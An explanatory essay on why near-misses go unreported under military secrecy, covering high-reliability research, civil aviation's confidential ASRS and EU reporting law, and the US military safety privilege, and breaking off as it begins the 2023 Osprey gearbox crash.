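# Learning from near-misses under military secrecy and classification

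## Why near-misses go unreported and what secrecy adds

A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't because of chance or a late recovery. For example, two airliners pass a few hundred feet apart, or a mechanic finds a wrench in an engine intake minutes before the pilot starts the engine. Airlines, nuclear power companies and armed forces collect reports of near-misses so they can fix weaknesses before someone is killed. This depends on people volunteering what they saw, often including their own mistakes, and on their reports reaching someone who can act on them.

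Armed forces have more trouble reporting near-misses and learning from them than most organizations do. Sailors who admit an error must do so to superiors who control promotions and can start disciplinary proceedings. Much of the most dangerous military equipment is also secret, including nuclear weapons, submarines, air defence missiles and now autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Scholars of organizations have debated since the 1980s whether institutions that operate such hazardous equipment can learn from their near-misses.

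The US military uses the word mishap for an unintended event that causes injury, death or damage, and it puts the most serious mishaps in Class A. A precursor is any earlier event or condition on a path that could end in an accident. Every near-miss is a precursor, but so is a cracked seal that nobody has noticed. Industries define near-misses differently. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, uses a broad definition. According to Georgetown University, it includes any occurrence short of an accident that affected, or could have affected, safe operation. For nuclear power, Blandford and May, in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, reserve the term for cases where a fault or error raises the risk of core damage so much that the US regulator sends an inspection team. By that definition, an event the regulator never hears of cannot be a near-miss.

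Disasters are too rare to learn from on their own. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, NASA had flown twenty-four shuttle missions without losing one, but a shuttle with a 12 percent chance of destruction on every flight would still survive twenty-four flights about one time in twenty. *The arrogance of optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988) recounts that a NASA manager testified to a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic booster failure. Engineers had by then found erosion on the O-rings, the seals in the booster joints, after earlier launches, and the design allowed for no erosion. Anyone who counted eroded rings instead of lost shuttles had several warnings. Blandford and May see the same pattern in reactors, where severe accidents often develop from earlier anomalies and incidents.

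### High reliability and normal accidents

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at Berkeley, began looking for organizations that seemed likely to fail but had not. Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. According to Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, they started with the Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Organizations that run hazardous operations with far fewer accidents than their complexity would suggest eventually became known as high-reliability organizations. One of the criteria Rochlin later set out is that such an organization avoids learning its main task by ordinary trial and error, for fear that "the first error will be the last trial", so it has to learn from events less serious than accidents.

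In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe summarize the findings as five habits. The first is a preoccupation with failure: managers encourage people to report errors and treat each lapse as a possible sign of weakness elsewhere. The other four are distrust of simple explanations, close attention to frontline work, the capacity to recover from surprises, and a readiness to let whoever knows most decide in an emergency, whatever their rank.

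The best illustration of the theory is an undated story Landau and Chisholm tell about the carrier USS Carl Vinson. A seaman told the Air Boss, the officer in charge of flight operations, that he had lost a wrench on deck. A jet engine can suck up a loose tool and explode. With about a dozen aircraft in the air, the Air Boss stopped all landings, diverted the planes to bases ashore and had hundreds of sailors comb the deck until they found the wrench. The next day the ship held a ceremony to commend the seaman, so everyone aboard saw him honored for reporting his own mistake, even though the report had considerably disrupted the day's flying.

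The ceremony apparently fit the way carriers worked. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts spent long periods aboard the Carl Vinson and the USS Enterprise, and reported in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flight operations if he saw danger. Superiors might review his judgment afterwards, but they did not penalize him for being wrong, and they often congratulated him in public for being right.

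The same researchers studied the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft. For each landing, crews must set four separate engines to match the aircraft's weight and speed, while as many as a dozen people around the ship listen in on the settings. By April 1987 the Enterprise had completed 250,000 landings, which required about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had caused the loss of an aircraft. Veterans estimated that the entire US fleet had six or seven serious errors in twenty years.

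According to a footnote to those figures, the Navy classed a wrong setting caught in time as "nonreportable", so nobody wrote it down. A wrong setting can send an aircraft off the end of the deck, so an error caught just before a landing is a near-miss. On board, the omission may have done little harm, since a dozen people had heard the error and the correction. Another ship would learn of it only if one of them transferred there or told the story in port. Rochlin and colleagues describe this as the Navy's way of spreading lessons, with people carrying "sea stories" as they rotate between ships. This works as long as the people who move are free to talk about what happened.

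Roberts concedes that most researchers in the field choose organizations they already believe to be reliable, so they seldom find out whether unreliable ones have the same habits. The Enterprise itself ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, and Rochlin and colleagues suspected that combining two usually separate exercises had contributed. A flight deck is also unusually favourable to candour, because the danger is visible and threatens the person who would otherwise keep quiet, and a lost wrench does not embarrass the most senior officers.

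The sociologist Charles Perrow had reached a gloomier view in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts interact in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee. In a tightly coupled one, each failure sets off the next before anyone can intervene. He called these accidents "normal" because the potential for them lies in the design, not because they happen often. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a small local fault and the operators' mistaken picture of the reactor's state together produced a crisis within hours. If Perrow is right, near-misses have limited value even when everyone reports them. Each exposes only one of many possible combinations of failures, and the repair may add parts that interact in new ways.

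In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used formerly classified archives to test the two theories on American nuclear weapons, and his conclusions were closer to Perrow's. His general objection to the optimists was that they assume an organization wants to know about its errors, when the people and offices within it have interests of their own. Someone who reports a close call invites blame, and a commander whose unit reports many of them looks worse than one whose unit keeps quiet. Senior officials have an interest in tracing the event to one operator's slip rather than to a design or procedure they approved. They can also present it as proof that the safeguards worked. Secrecy then keeps the event from outsiders who have no stake in a flattering account of it, and from other units that face the same hazard.

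Self-interest can keep bad news from superiors even without a secrecy rule. Landau and Chisholm repeat a story from Tom Wicker of the *New York Times*. During the Vietnam War, his paper reported that Buddhists had seized the radio station in Hue. Secretary of State Dean Rusk telephoned the American consul there, who denied it, and that evening Rusk accused the paper of lying. Weeks later the consul told Wicker that the report had been true. He had gathered from Rusk's manner that Rusk did not want it to be.

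The commendation on the Carl Vinson can be read as a deliberate remedy for this problem. Commanders can change what subordinates expect to happen after admitting a mistake, and some carrier commanders seem to do so. But the carrier evidence doesn't show whether commanders would be as generous when the admission reflects badly on them.

### Reading a lucky escape as a success

Both sides of that argument assume that someone has recognized the near-miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested whether people do. They asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one. Only the manager whose mission failed got a significantly different rating. The NASA participants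 made this mistake too, so technical experience evidently doesn't prevent it.

A second set of experiments tested how knowing about near-misses affects people's later decisions. The materials included a simulation in which students, playing for payoffs, set a vehicle's daily operations and could look up estimates of damage to its wheels. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same data on failures but gave one group an extra paragraph describing earlier near-misses. The people who knew of the near-misses chose the riskier option more readily.

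Surviving an uncertain danger once is weak evidence that it is smaller than feared. To take invented numbers, suppose a manoeuvre carries either a 40 percent or a 10 percent chance of disaster, and the two are equally likely beforehand, for an average of 25 percent. After one safe passage, Bayes' rule lowers the average to 22 percent. Feeling somewhat safer after a near-miss could therefore be reasonable. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation but concluded that something else was happening, because their participants felt safer without necessarily lowering the probability they assigned to failure. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling comes from quick association and the probability from deliberate rules, so one can change without the other.

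The wording of a near-miss account affects how cautious people are afterward. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) extended this research to natural hazards such as hurricanes in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. The research distinguishes accounts that stress resilience (the precautions held) from those that stress vulnerability (only luck prevented the accident). According to AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, a summary for workplace safety specialists, people take substantially fewer precautions after a resilient account, while a vulnerable account leaves them about as cautious as people who heard of no near-miss. This suggests that an official summary praising the safeguards could do more harm than silence.

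Pilots can also misread close calls. Dolan (2019), in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, reported on a study linking this to outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007 to test whether an airline's safety improved after accidents and after different kinds of near-misses. The study used a regression for counts of rare events that compares each airline with itself over time. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other companies' accidents, and near-misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near-misses that carried no clear sign of danger. The data are observational, so airlines may have changed for reasons the records do not show. Commercial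 aviation collects and shares near-miss reports far more thoroughly than most industries, so if airlines overlook the undramatic ones, a closed military program probably overlooks more.

Software may produce many undramatic near-misses. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that many of the most consequential failures of deployed AI systems look plausible, and that people come to treat them as routine before anyone sees a hazard. The paper is a perspective piece with no new data on how often this happens, but the mechanism fits the airline result.

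Dillon and Tinsley's recommendation is hard to reconcile with Sagan's. They regard the failure to hold managers accountable for near-misses as a lost chance to learn. Their participants were shown the near-miss, but in a squadron somebody has to volunteer it first, and fewer people will if accountability means punishment. The usual compromise is a just culture, a policy of not punishing honest error while still punishing recklessness and deliberate violation. It helps only if people trust whoever decides which is which. In *Lessons learned in blood*, Tinsley (2023) accepts that poor leadership is sometimes at fault when organizations ignore near-misses, but adds that more basic psychology also plays a part. A service could remove every penalty for reporting and still receive few reports, because its people believe that nothing happened.

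### Three ways of closing information, and two ways of failing to learn

Military secrecy about accidents consists of at least three practices, with different rules and effects.

Only people with a security clearance may see classified information, because its release could damage national security. Officials often also compartmentalize it, so that even cleared people see only what their own task requires. An engineer with a top secret clearance may not know about a fault in another program that uses the same component.

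Under the American safety privilege, the services keep confidential witness statements and investigators' deliberations from safety investigations out of courts, disciplinary proceedings and public release. This privileged information need not be classified; the services promise to protect it so that witnesses will talk.

Other information is withheld even though no law restricts it. Offices fail to publish or share it out of embarrassment, caution, habit or lack of staff. Outsiders often cannot tell whether information is classified or only withheld, and officials sometimes have a motive to obscure the difference. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information forbade officials to classify anything to conceal error or prevent embarrassment, which suggests that this was a known temptation.

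Learning can break down because nobody reports the event, or because the report never reaches anyone who can use it. Challenger is an example of the second, though no classification was involved. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued for a postponement the night before the launch. According to Landau and Chisholm, their warning never reached the NASA official who made the final decision.

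Privilege should bring in more reports, but in return fewer people outside the safety system can read them. Classification does most of its damage after a report is filed, by stopping it at the edge of a compartment. It can also discourage reporting if the only convenient channel is not cleared for the subject and using it would be an offence. Withholding has no offsetting benefit unless the office is protecting a source. People who report and never hear of any result tend to stop reporting.

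### What pooling is worth

A small calculation shows how the two breakdowns combine. All its numbers are invented. Twelve units operate the same equipment, and each experiences one particular precursor once a year on average. The events are independent of one another and follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. One occurrence looks like bad luck and two like coincidence, so whoever reads the reports notices a pattern only at the third within a year. If the reader can expect λ reports a year, the chance of getting at least three is

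P = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2).

A unit that sees only its own events has λ = 1 and an 8 percent chance of noticing. An office that receives reports from all twelve units has λ = 12 and is almost certain to notice. Now suppose that each event has only a one-in-four chance of being reported, and that unreported events stay unknown even to the unit where they happened. The expected count falls to 0.25 for the isolated unit and 3 for the office, and their chances of noticing fall to 0.2 percent and 58 percent. Compartmentalization lies between the isolated unit and the office, and one can model it as three groups of four units that share reports only within their group.

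| Who reads the reports | Every event reported | One event in four reported |
|---|---|---|
| One unit alone | 8% | 0.2% |
| A compartment of four units | 76% | 8% |
| An office pooling all twelve | over 99.9% | 58% |

On these figures, an office that hears from twelve reluctant units does much better than a single unit that reports everything. Learning within separate compartments is tolerable if everyone reports, but it nearly stops when few people do, so a service with both secrecy and fear of blame loses more than it would expect from either alone.

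Crew turnover limits how much an isolated unit gains by waiting longer. With full reporting, its third event comes after three years on average, two years after the first. Rochlin and colleagues found that a carrier replaces nearly its entire crew about every forty months. If people leave at a steady rate, more than half of the crew who saw the first event will be gone before the third.

The model overstates the pooled office's effectiveness in some respects. It assumes that an analyst recognizes that three reports describe the same problem, which is harder when details have been removed from each to protect a source or a secret, and when the reports arrive among thousands of unrelated ones. The model also covers only noticing the problem, and someone with a budget still has to act on it.

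The least realistic assumption is that the three-quarters of near-misses that go unreported are a random sample. People hold back the reports that would hurt them most. They report a faulty gauge nearly every time, but may report a precursor that involves a broken rule only one time in fifty. At that rate, the office would expect about one report of the precursor every four years, and its chance of seeing three in one year would be roughly 0.2 percent, no better than the isolated unit's in the table's last column. The office could have a database full of other reports and still miss the pattern. This risk is a large part of the case for the confidential reporting that civil aviation adopted.

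## Civil aviation's confidential reporting system

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud toward Dulles airport, near Washington, when it hit the western slope of Mount Weather in Virginia. All 92 people aboard died. Nothing was wrong with the Boeing 727. A controller had cleared it for the approach 44 nautical miles from the airport without giving a minimum altitude, and the captain took the clearance as permission to descend directly to 1,800 feet. The side-view diagram on his chart showed that figure, which applied only much closer to the airport. He noticed on the map view that a nearby segment had a minimum of 3,400 feet, discussed it with his crew and decided it did not apply to them.

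Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach. They cleared the high ground and landed, and only realized they had descended too early when they reviewed the chart afterwards. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies the airline as United. The crew reported the mistake through a program United had started that January, which let pilots report anonymously and without punishment.

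The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, found that the airline's representative had contacted the Dulles tower and had come away believing that controllers would hold back this clearance until a flight was about 30 miles out, and would watch the flight on radar when they had time. The airline also asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and all read it correctly. The airline therefore made no recommendation to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and employs the controllers. It sent a notice about early descents to its own crews, but TWA's pilots never saw it.

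Better sharing might have saved Flight 514, but the FAA had already received warnings. The US Air Force had questioned the FAA's approach procedures in 1967. In July 1970 TWA itself wrote to the FAA that clearances without an altitude were potentially disastrous. The FAA sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December but cancelled it about six months later. After the crash, FAA officials testified that they had not known of any possible misunderstanding, but the NTSB did not accept this. TWA's managers already knew about the danger in general, and United's report would have identified a particular runway and chart where it arose.

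Witnesses also told the investigators that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. They wanted the FAA to set up a reporting system that gave immunity to anyone who reported.

### A recipient with no power to punish

The FAA's first version of the program, in May 1975, invited people to report to the FAA itself. The agency soon realized that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the program, as it explained in a passage quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. In August 1975, NASA agreed with the FAA to receive and analyze the reports instead. NASA employs aviation researchers but has no power over anyone's licence. The FAA paid for the new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

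A second argument for an outside recipient is that a regulator may prefer not to solicit reports that make it look bad, as Wei and Heim (2025) point out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Flight 514 fits this argument well, because a pilot who complained about an ambiguous clearance was complaining about the FAA's own controllers and manuals.

Anyone can file a report, on paper or online. Two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics screen each report within five working days. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's name still attached in both cases. The analysts combine the remaining reports that describe the same event and choose which to study in full. They may telephone the reporter with questions.

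NASA then de-identifies the report. The top of the form is a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA time-stamps and sends back without keeping a copy. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved, check the coding, enter the record in a public database and destroy the original. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the current terms, states that the system has had no breach of confidentiality under NASA. The drawback of de-identification is that nobody can go back to the reporters with a new question if a pattern emerges two years later.

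When a report points to a hazard that someone could fix, NASA sends a de-identified alert to whoever is responsible. It issues urgent alerts as Alert Bulletins and the rest as For Your Information notices, and discusses some of them in a monthly teleconference with the FAA. In 2023 one of these notices concerned the holding pattern at a navigation beacon called Gipper. An FAA office confirmed that the published chart and the controllers' chart gave different directions for the pattern, and promised a correction by October. A similar mismatch between what pilots and controllers assumed had caused the Dulles crash.

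The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 106,087 in all of 2023. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives totals of over 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts by April 2026, or roughly one alert for every 280 reports. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to the White House budget office, gives an upper estimate of 126,000 reports a year and a contract cost of about $3 million, or around $24 a report.

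### The terms of the immunity

Pilots get two separate protections. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using a report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. But the FAA may learn of the same violation in another way, for instance because a controller saw it on radar. It can then still record a finding of violation, but under the FAA circular it will impose no fine and no licence suspension if all of the following hold:

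- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person lacks the competence or qualifications for the licence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

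The time-stamped strip is the proof. Air traffic controllers come under a separate program with its own terms.

Because the waiver excludes accidents, it is in effect a waiver for near-misses, and its protection depends partly on luck. Under these terms, the United crew could have claimed it, but the TWA crew, had they survived, could not have claimed it for the same misreading. The exclusion is understandable, since courts and bereaved families want a full account of a crash.

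### What the reports cannot do

Nobody can calculate an accident rate from voluntary reports. NASA's intake of reports fell by 39 percent between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but that drop is almost no evidence of how safe the remaining flights were. People in different occupations also differ in how readily they report. In June 2026, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), airline and air taxi pilots sent in 5,792 reports and mechanics 289, a gap probably due more to habit and incentives than to how often each group makes errors. ACSF (2026), a safety foundation for charter operators, concluded that the voluntary reports in its own sector show where risk is concentrated but not how much it has changed.

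Researchers can sometimes estimate how many incidents go unreported. Wei and Heim cite a study by Dolbeer that estimated that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft were reported. But bird strikes tend to leave physical evidence, while an early descent that causes no harm may be known only to the crew.

The usual reply is that people can identify a hazard without knowing how often it occurs. One report of a misleading chart is reason enough to look at the chart. This seems right for hazards that someone can check directly, but much less so when an agency has to decide which of fifty hazards to spend money on.

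Shackelford, a law firm, notes that some people regard the program as a "get out of jail free" card. A pilot who files to protect a licence may well shade the story, and NASA does not verify reports. Pilots also have more incentive to report events that the FAA could discover anyway, such as flying at the wrong altitude in radar coverage, than events that leave no trace. But a self-interested report still describes the event, and the waiver encourages reports from people who broke a rule themselves, who would otherwise be the least likely to file.

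The system's most serious weakness is that nobody is required to act on a report. NASA acknowledges that ASRS has no direct authority to correct anything. In August 2026, the ASRS newsletter printed an account from a controller who had watched a jet on approach to Teterboro, New Jersey, converge with a small aircraft that was not in radio contact with him or the tower. He begged anyone who cared about safety to review the approach, adding that "Controllers have been screaming about this for years." The situation resembles that of 1970, except that there is now a better channel for reporting. Recorded data can also go unused, as did the data on close encounters before the 2025 midair collision over Washington.

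Defenders can answer that NASA's lack of authority makes the system trustworthy, because a NASA that could order changes would be a second regulator. Publishing the reports still puts some pressure on the FAA, since a pilots' union or a reporter can read the Teterboro account and ask the agency about it. This pressure is weak and slow, but there is none where the reports are secret.

It is hard to establish whether the system prevents accidents. NASA, which operates ASRS, lists it among the influences on the 1981 rule against non-essential cockpit conversation at critical stages of flight and on the development of collision-avoidance equipment, but concedes that nobody can know how many accidents did not happen. Still, the improvements that can be checked, such as corrected charts and repainted taxiways, are real and cost little.

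### Airline programs and European law

Most reports no longer go to NASA first. Of the 126,000 in NASA's estimate, airlines forward 107,100, or 85 percent, from their internal systems. Many of these come from Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which representatives of the airline, the employees' union and the FAA review each report together and agree on a response. Many airline employees therefore report first to a committee that includes both their employer and the regulator. They accept this, apparently because the rules are written down and their union is on the committee. Direct reporting to NASA matters most for private pilots and people at small companies, many of whom have no other protected channel.

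Airlines also analyze recorded flight data through flight operational quality assurance programs, in which software searches recordings of routine flights for events such as an approach flown too fast or too low. This can detect events the crew didn't notice, and because the airline knows how many flights it recorded, it can calculate how often they occur. The recordings don't show why a crew acted as it did, so programs commonly let a trusted intermediary ask the crew without giving their names to management.

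The European Union has gone further and made much of the reporting compulsory. Under Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, pilots, controllers, mechanics and others must report listed types of safety event within 72 hours, and their organizations have another 72 hours to inform the national authority. Organizations must also analyze the reports they receive. If they find an actual or potential risk, they must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and final results, in principle, within three months. This partly remedies the Teterboro problem, because someone must at least respond in writing.

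The regulation adds voluntary channels and a just-culture rule. States may not bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent violations that they learn of only through a report, and employers may not penalize staff based on a report. The rule does not protect wilful misconduct or gross disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies. The reports go into a central European repository that, unlike NASA's database, the public cannot search.

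### What armed forces have copied

Copying the aviation system's design does not guarantee reports. NASA runs a nearly identical system for American railways, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. An important difference seems to be that a pilot can report to NASA without the airline's approval, while a railway worker is protected only if the employer has signed an agreement. An armed force is an employer that also investigates and punishes its own members.

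The US Air Force started an Aviation Safety Action Program in 2009, modelled on the airlines', and the Army, the Navy and several allied air forces have similar ones. The Air Force also has a version of the flight-data programs, which The Mobility Forum's *Military Flight Operations Quality Assurance* (2025) describes as nonpunitive and identity-protected. The services have adopted voluntary reporting, protection of names and the analysis of routine flights, but have only partly adopted the civil system's other features.

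Air Force crews' reports still go to someone inside the service. In The Mobility Forum's *Risk Management* (2020), Air Force safety staff urged crews to give their names, because a follow-up conversation with one reporter had exposed a problem with a tool for scoring a mission's risk. NASA's analysts also telephone reporters to learn more, but they then send the name back, and they don't work for the reporter's service. Military crews can file with NASA too, although the FAA's waiver does not bind a military commander. NASA's June 2026 count includes 1,218 reports under "Military/Other", a category too mixed to show how many came from the armed forces.

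The promise not to punish depends on service instructions and on commanders' willingness to honour them. The safety privilege is a separate protection that covers statements to mishap investigators. The Air Force's definition of just culture matches the European one almost word for word, but the European definition is law, and employees can complain to a designated national body if an employer ignores it. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) instead asks each commander to define acceptable behaviour and assure crews that honest mistakes are safe to report. A good commander can do this very well, but crews must decide whether to trust each new commander.

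That article appeared because reports from the Air Force's transport and tanker fleet were falling, from 688 in fiscal 2024 to a projected 543 in 2025. It considers fewer flying hours, too much paperwork and doubts about the program's value as possible causes, but acknowledges that the cause is unknown. It adds that crews often dismiss an event as not "ASAP worthy" because they expect a report to involve a brush with death. This seems similar to the tendency to overlook undramatic near-misses that Dillon and Tinsley found at NASA, and stronger promises of immunity wouldn't correct it.

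The command that runs the military transport fleet posts results on what it calls a scoreboard, but gives some details only to people who filed reports and left contact information. It also has an agreement to share reports with the FAA's program for controllers while protecting identities. In this agreement, the armed forces come closest to the shared interest that makes the civil system work. Airlines compete for passengers, but they use the same airports and often the same aircraft, and a crash at one airline frightens customers of all of them. Military transports fly through the same airspace, so their crews and civilian controllers benefit from reading each other's reports.

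A military adversary, unlike a rival airline, could exploit the knowledge that a missile battery misidentifies aircraft. The Air Force has since opened its program to every occupation and renamed it the Airman Safety Action Program. The U.S. Air Force's *Take Action ASAP!* promotes it to nuclear missile crews, who can use it to report a fall hazard or a confusing checklist. But they should not use an ordinary web form to describe a hazard in a classified part of the weapon.

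## The American military safety privilege and the V-22 Osprey

An American military crew that reports a near-miss depends mainly on its commander's promise not to punish anyone. The safety privilege, which federal courts have recognized since 1963, gives witnesses to a crash stronger protection. The services argue that witnesses will tell investigators everything only if nobody can use it against them, and that preventing accidents this way is worth the loss of openness.

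The V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an airplane, is a good test of that argument. In November 2023 an Osprey's gearbox broke up off Japan, and all eight people aboard died. Engineers had already traced ten in-flight failures to a defect in the metal of the gears and related parts.

### State secrets and safety secrets

The safety privilege is easy to confuse with the state secrets privilege, because both come from lawsuits over Air Force crashes.

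In October 1948 an engine fire brought down a B-29 bomber near Waycross, Georgia, during a test of secret electronic equipment, and nine of the 13 men aboard died. The widows of three civilian observers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused to show it to them or to the trial judge. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the refusal. It recognized a privilege for evidence whose disclosure carries a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, and it let the government withhold the report without showing it to a judge.

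The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and a daughter of one of the observers obtained it. It contained little about the secret equipment, but it recorded that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields that its own technical orders required to guard against engine fires. This pointed to negligence, which the widows had been trying to prove. In 2005 a federal appeals court refused to reopen the case, saying that the government's original secrecy claim could reasonably have covered details of the bomber and its mission. People still dispute whether the officials were hiding negligence or were only overcautious. No judge had read the report when the Supreme Court ruled, so nobody outside the government could have known which was true.

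The safety privilege began with a lawsuit by Jack Machin, the only survivor of a B-25 that crashed after taking off from Denver in May 1956. He remembered a propeller spinning too fast and sued the propeller's manufacturer, United Aircraft. The Air Force let him look briefly at its accident report but would not let him copy it or take notes. Its Inspector General argued that investigators could not compel testimony, so they promised to use witnesses' statements only for flight safety. Without that promise, he said, testimony would often be "less than fully factual", and manufacturers' representatives who helped investigators could not be expected to find fault with their own companies. The Air Force did not claim that the report contained military secrets.

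In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, largely accepted this. It protected the testimony of private parties who had helped with the investigation, any conclusions based on that testimony, and the Air Force's deliberations about policy. But it did not protect the findings of Air Force mechanics who had examined the wreckage, because the prospect of a lawsuit would not inhibit them. When the Air Force then offered only selected extracts, the court ordered it to give the mechanics' complete reports to the trial court, which would decide what was privileged. The court distinguished the case from *Reynolds* because a judge can read a report that contains no military secrets without doing substantial harm.

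*United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984) prevented litigants from using the Freedom of Information Act to get around this ruling. An Air Force pilot injured while ejecting from his aircraft had sued the makers of the ejection equipment, who then tried to get the confidential statements under the act. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the act's exemption for internal government documents covered the statements. Otherwise, anyone could use a records request to get material that a court would refuse them in a lawsuit. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Protection of Safety Information*, a training course for investigators, notes that courts have occasionally narrowed the Pentagon's interpretation of the privilege.

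The two privileges can apply to the same crash but work independently. For instance, the safety privilege does not cover raw data from a flight recorder, but officials must still check some of that data for sensitive military content before releasing it. A service can also share privileged findings with thousands of people who lack security clearances, provided that they use the findings only to prevent mishaps.

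### Two investigations of one crash

After a serious aircraft accident, the service that lost the aircraft normally conducts two inquiries. Department of Defense Instruction 6055.07, *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), sets out the rules and calls one of the two, the accident investigation, a "legal investigation".

| | Safety investigation | Accident investigation |
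|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent another mishap | Gather facts for courts, claims, discipline and the public |
| Promises of confidentiality | Allowed in some cases | None |
| Evidence | All of it, including the accident investigators' work | Wreckage, recordings, other factual evidence and its own interviews |
| Report | Findings, causes and recommendations stay privileged | The service can release it |

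Nobody may serve on both the safety and accident investigations of the same mishap. Safety investigators must give accident investigators the factual evidence but withhold anything privileged.

A safety investigator may promise a witness confidentiality in inquiries into aviation mishaps, friendly fire, and mishaps involving complex systems or military-unique equipment and operations. In other inquiries, the head of the military department must authorize the promise. The investigator must make the promise explicitly and document it, and may offer it only when a witness would not otherwise cooperate fully, not as a blanket assurance to all witnesses. The promise covers only what the witness tells the safety investigator. If a mechanic admits in confidence that he skipped an inspection, the accident investigators can still ask him about it, and he has no protection if he repeats the admission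 to them.

Witnesses may not notice how narrow this promise is. The Mobility Forum's *What Every Aircraft Maintainer Needs to Know* (2025) tells Air Force mechanics that investigators must inform everyone involved that the service does not use privileged information for punishment. That is correct, but a nervous mechanic could easily mistake it for the blanket assurance that the instruction forbids.

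If safety investigators find evidence that a crime caused the mishap, they must suspend their work, preserve the evidence, and notify criminal investigators and the officer who convened the inquiry. That officer decides whether the inquiry will continue. In the Marine Corps, investigators then give the factual evidence to legal investigators but send privileged material to the Naval Safety Center. The Marine Corps course warns that officials sometimes misunderstand these rules and halt safety inquiries unnecessarily, so the service doesn't find root causes or fix them.

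Congress has regulated the public inquiry in Title 10 of the US Code. Under section 2254, a service must release unclassified tapes, scientific reports and other facts on request, even before the final report, if that report would include them and early release would not harm the investigations or national security. The accident investigators must give an opinion on the cause if they have enough evidence, and otherwise describe the factors that contributed. Nobody may use that opinion as evidence in a civil or criminal case. Section 2255 requires most members of the board investigating a Class A accident to come from outside the unit involved. If the board is a single officer, that officer must also come from outside the unit.

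Few people outside the services can read a safety report. The chair and the senior minority member of each Armed Services Committee can request a briefing and read the relevant parts there, but under a 1989 agreement they may not share them with other members or their own staff. A service's safety center can remove identifying details and release the rest, including the findings. Under the instruction, however, it may not do this with privileged reports on mishaps that are too well known to disguise. The services may release findings after 30 years.

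These rules give near-misses much less protection. The instruction requires the services to investigate Class A, B and C mishaps and work-related Class D ones, but lets them decide how to handle events below those thresholds. According to the Marine Corps course, only the senior member of a full Safety Investigation Board may promise confidentiality, so an investigator in an ordinary unit cannot. The course also lists hazard reports among the documents that the service may release to the public. A marine who reports a hazard before anyone is hurt may therefore have less legal protection than one who first mentions it to investigators after a crash. Civil pilots have the opposite arrangement, since the FAA's waiver of penalties covers near-misses but not accidents.

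### Forty-nine minutes

On November 29, 2023, an Air Force Osprey with the call sign Gundam 22 left the Marine air station at Iwakuni, Japan, to join an exercise. An Osprey has a gearbox at each wingtip that drives a large rotor. Magnetic detectors in the gearbox oil collect metal chips, which can be harmless debris or pieces of a failing gear. When a detector picks up a small chip, an electric current burns it off and the crew sees a "chip burn" message. If a chip won't burn off after three attempts, the crew gets a more serious warning.

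At the time, the first two chip burns required no immediate action. After the third, the crew was supposed to land "as soon as practical", which left the choice to the pilot. The more serious warning meant landing "as soon as possible". The crew had to land immediately only if that warning came with other symptoms, such as abnormal oil pressure or strong vibration.

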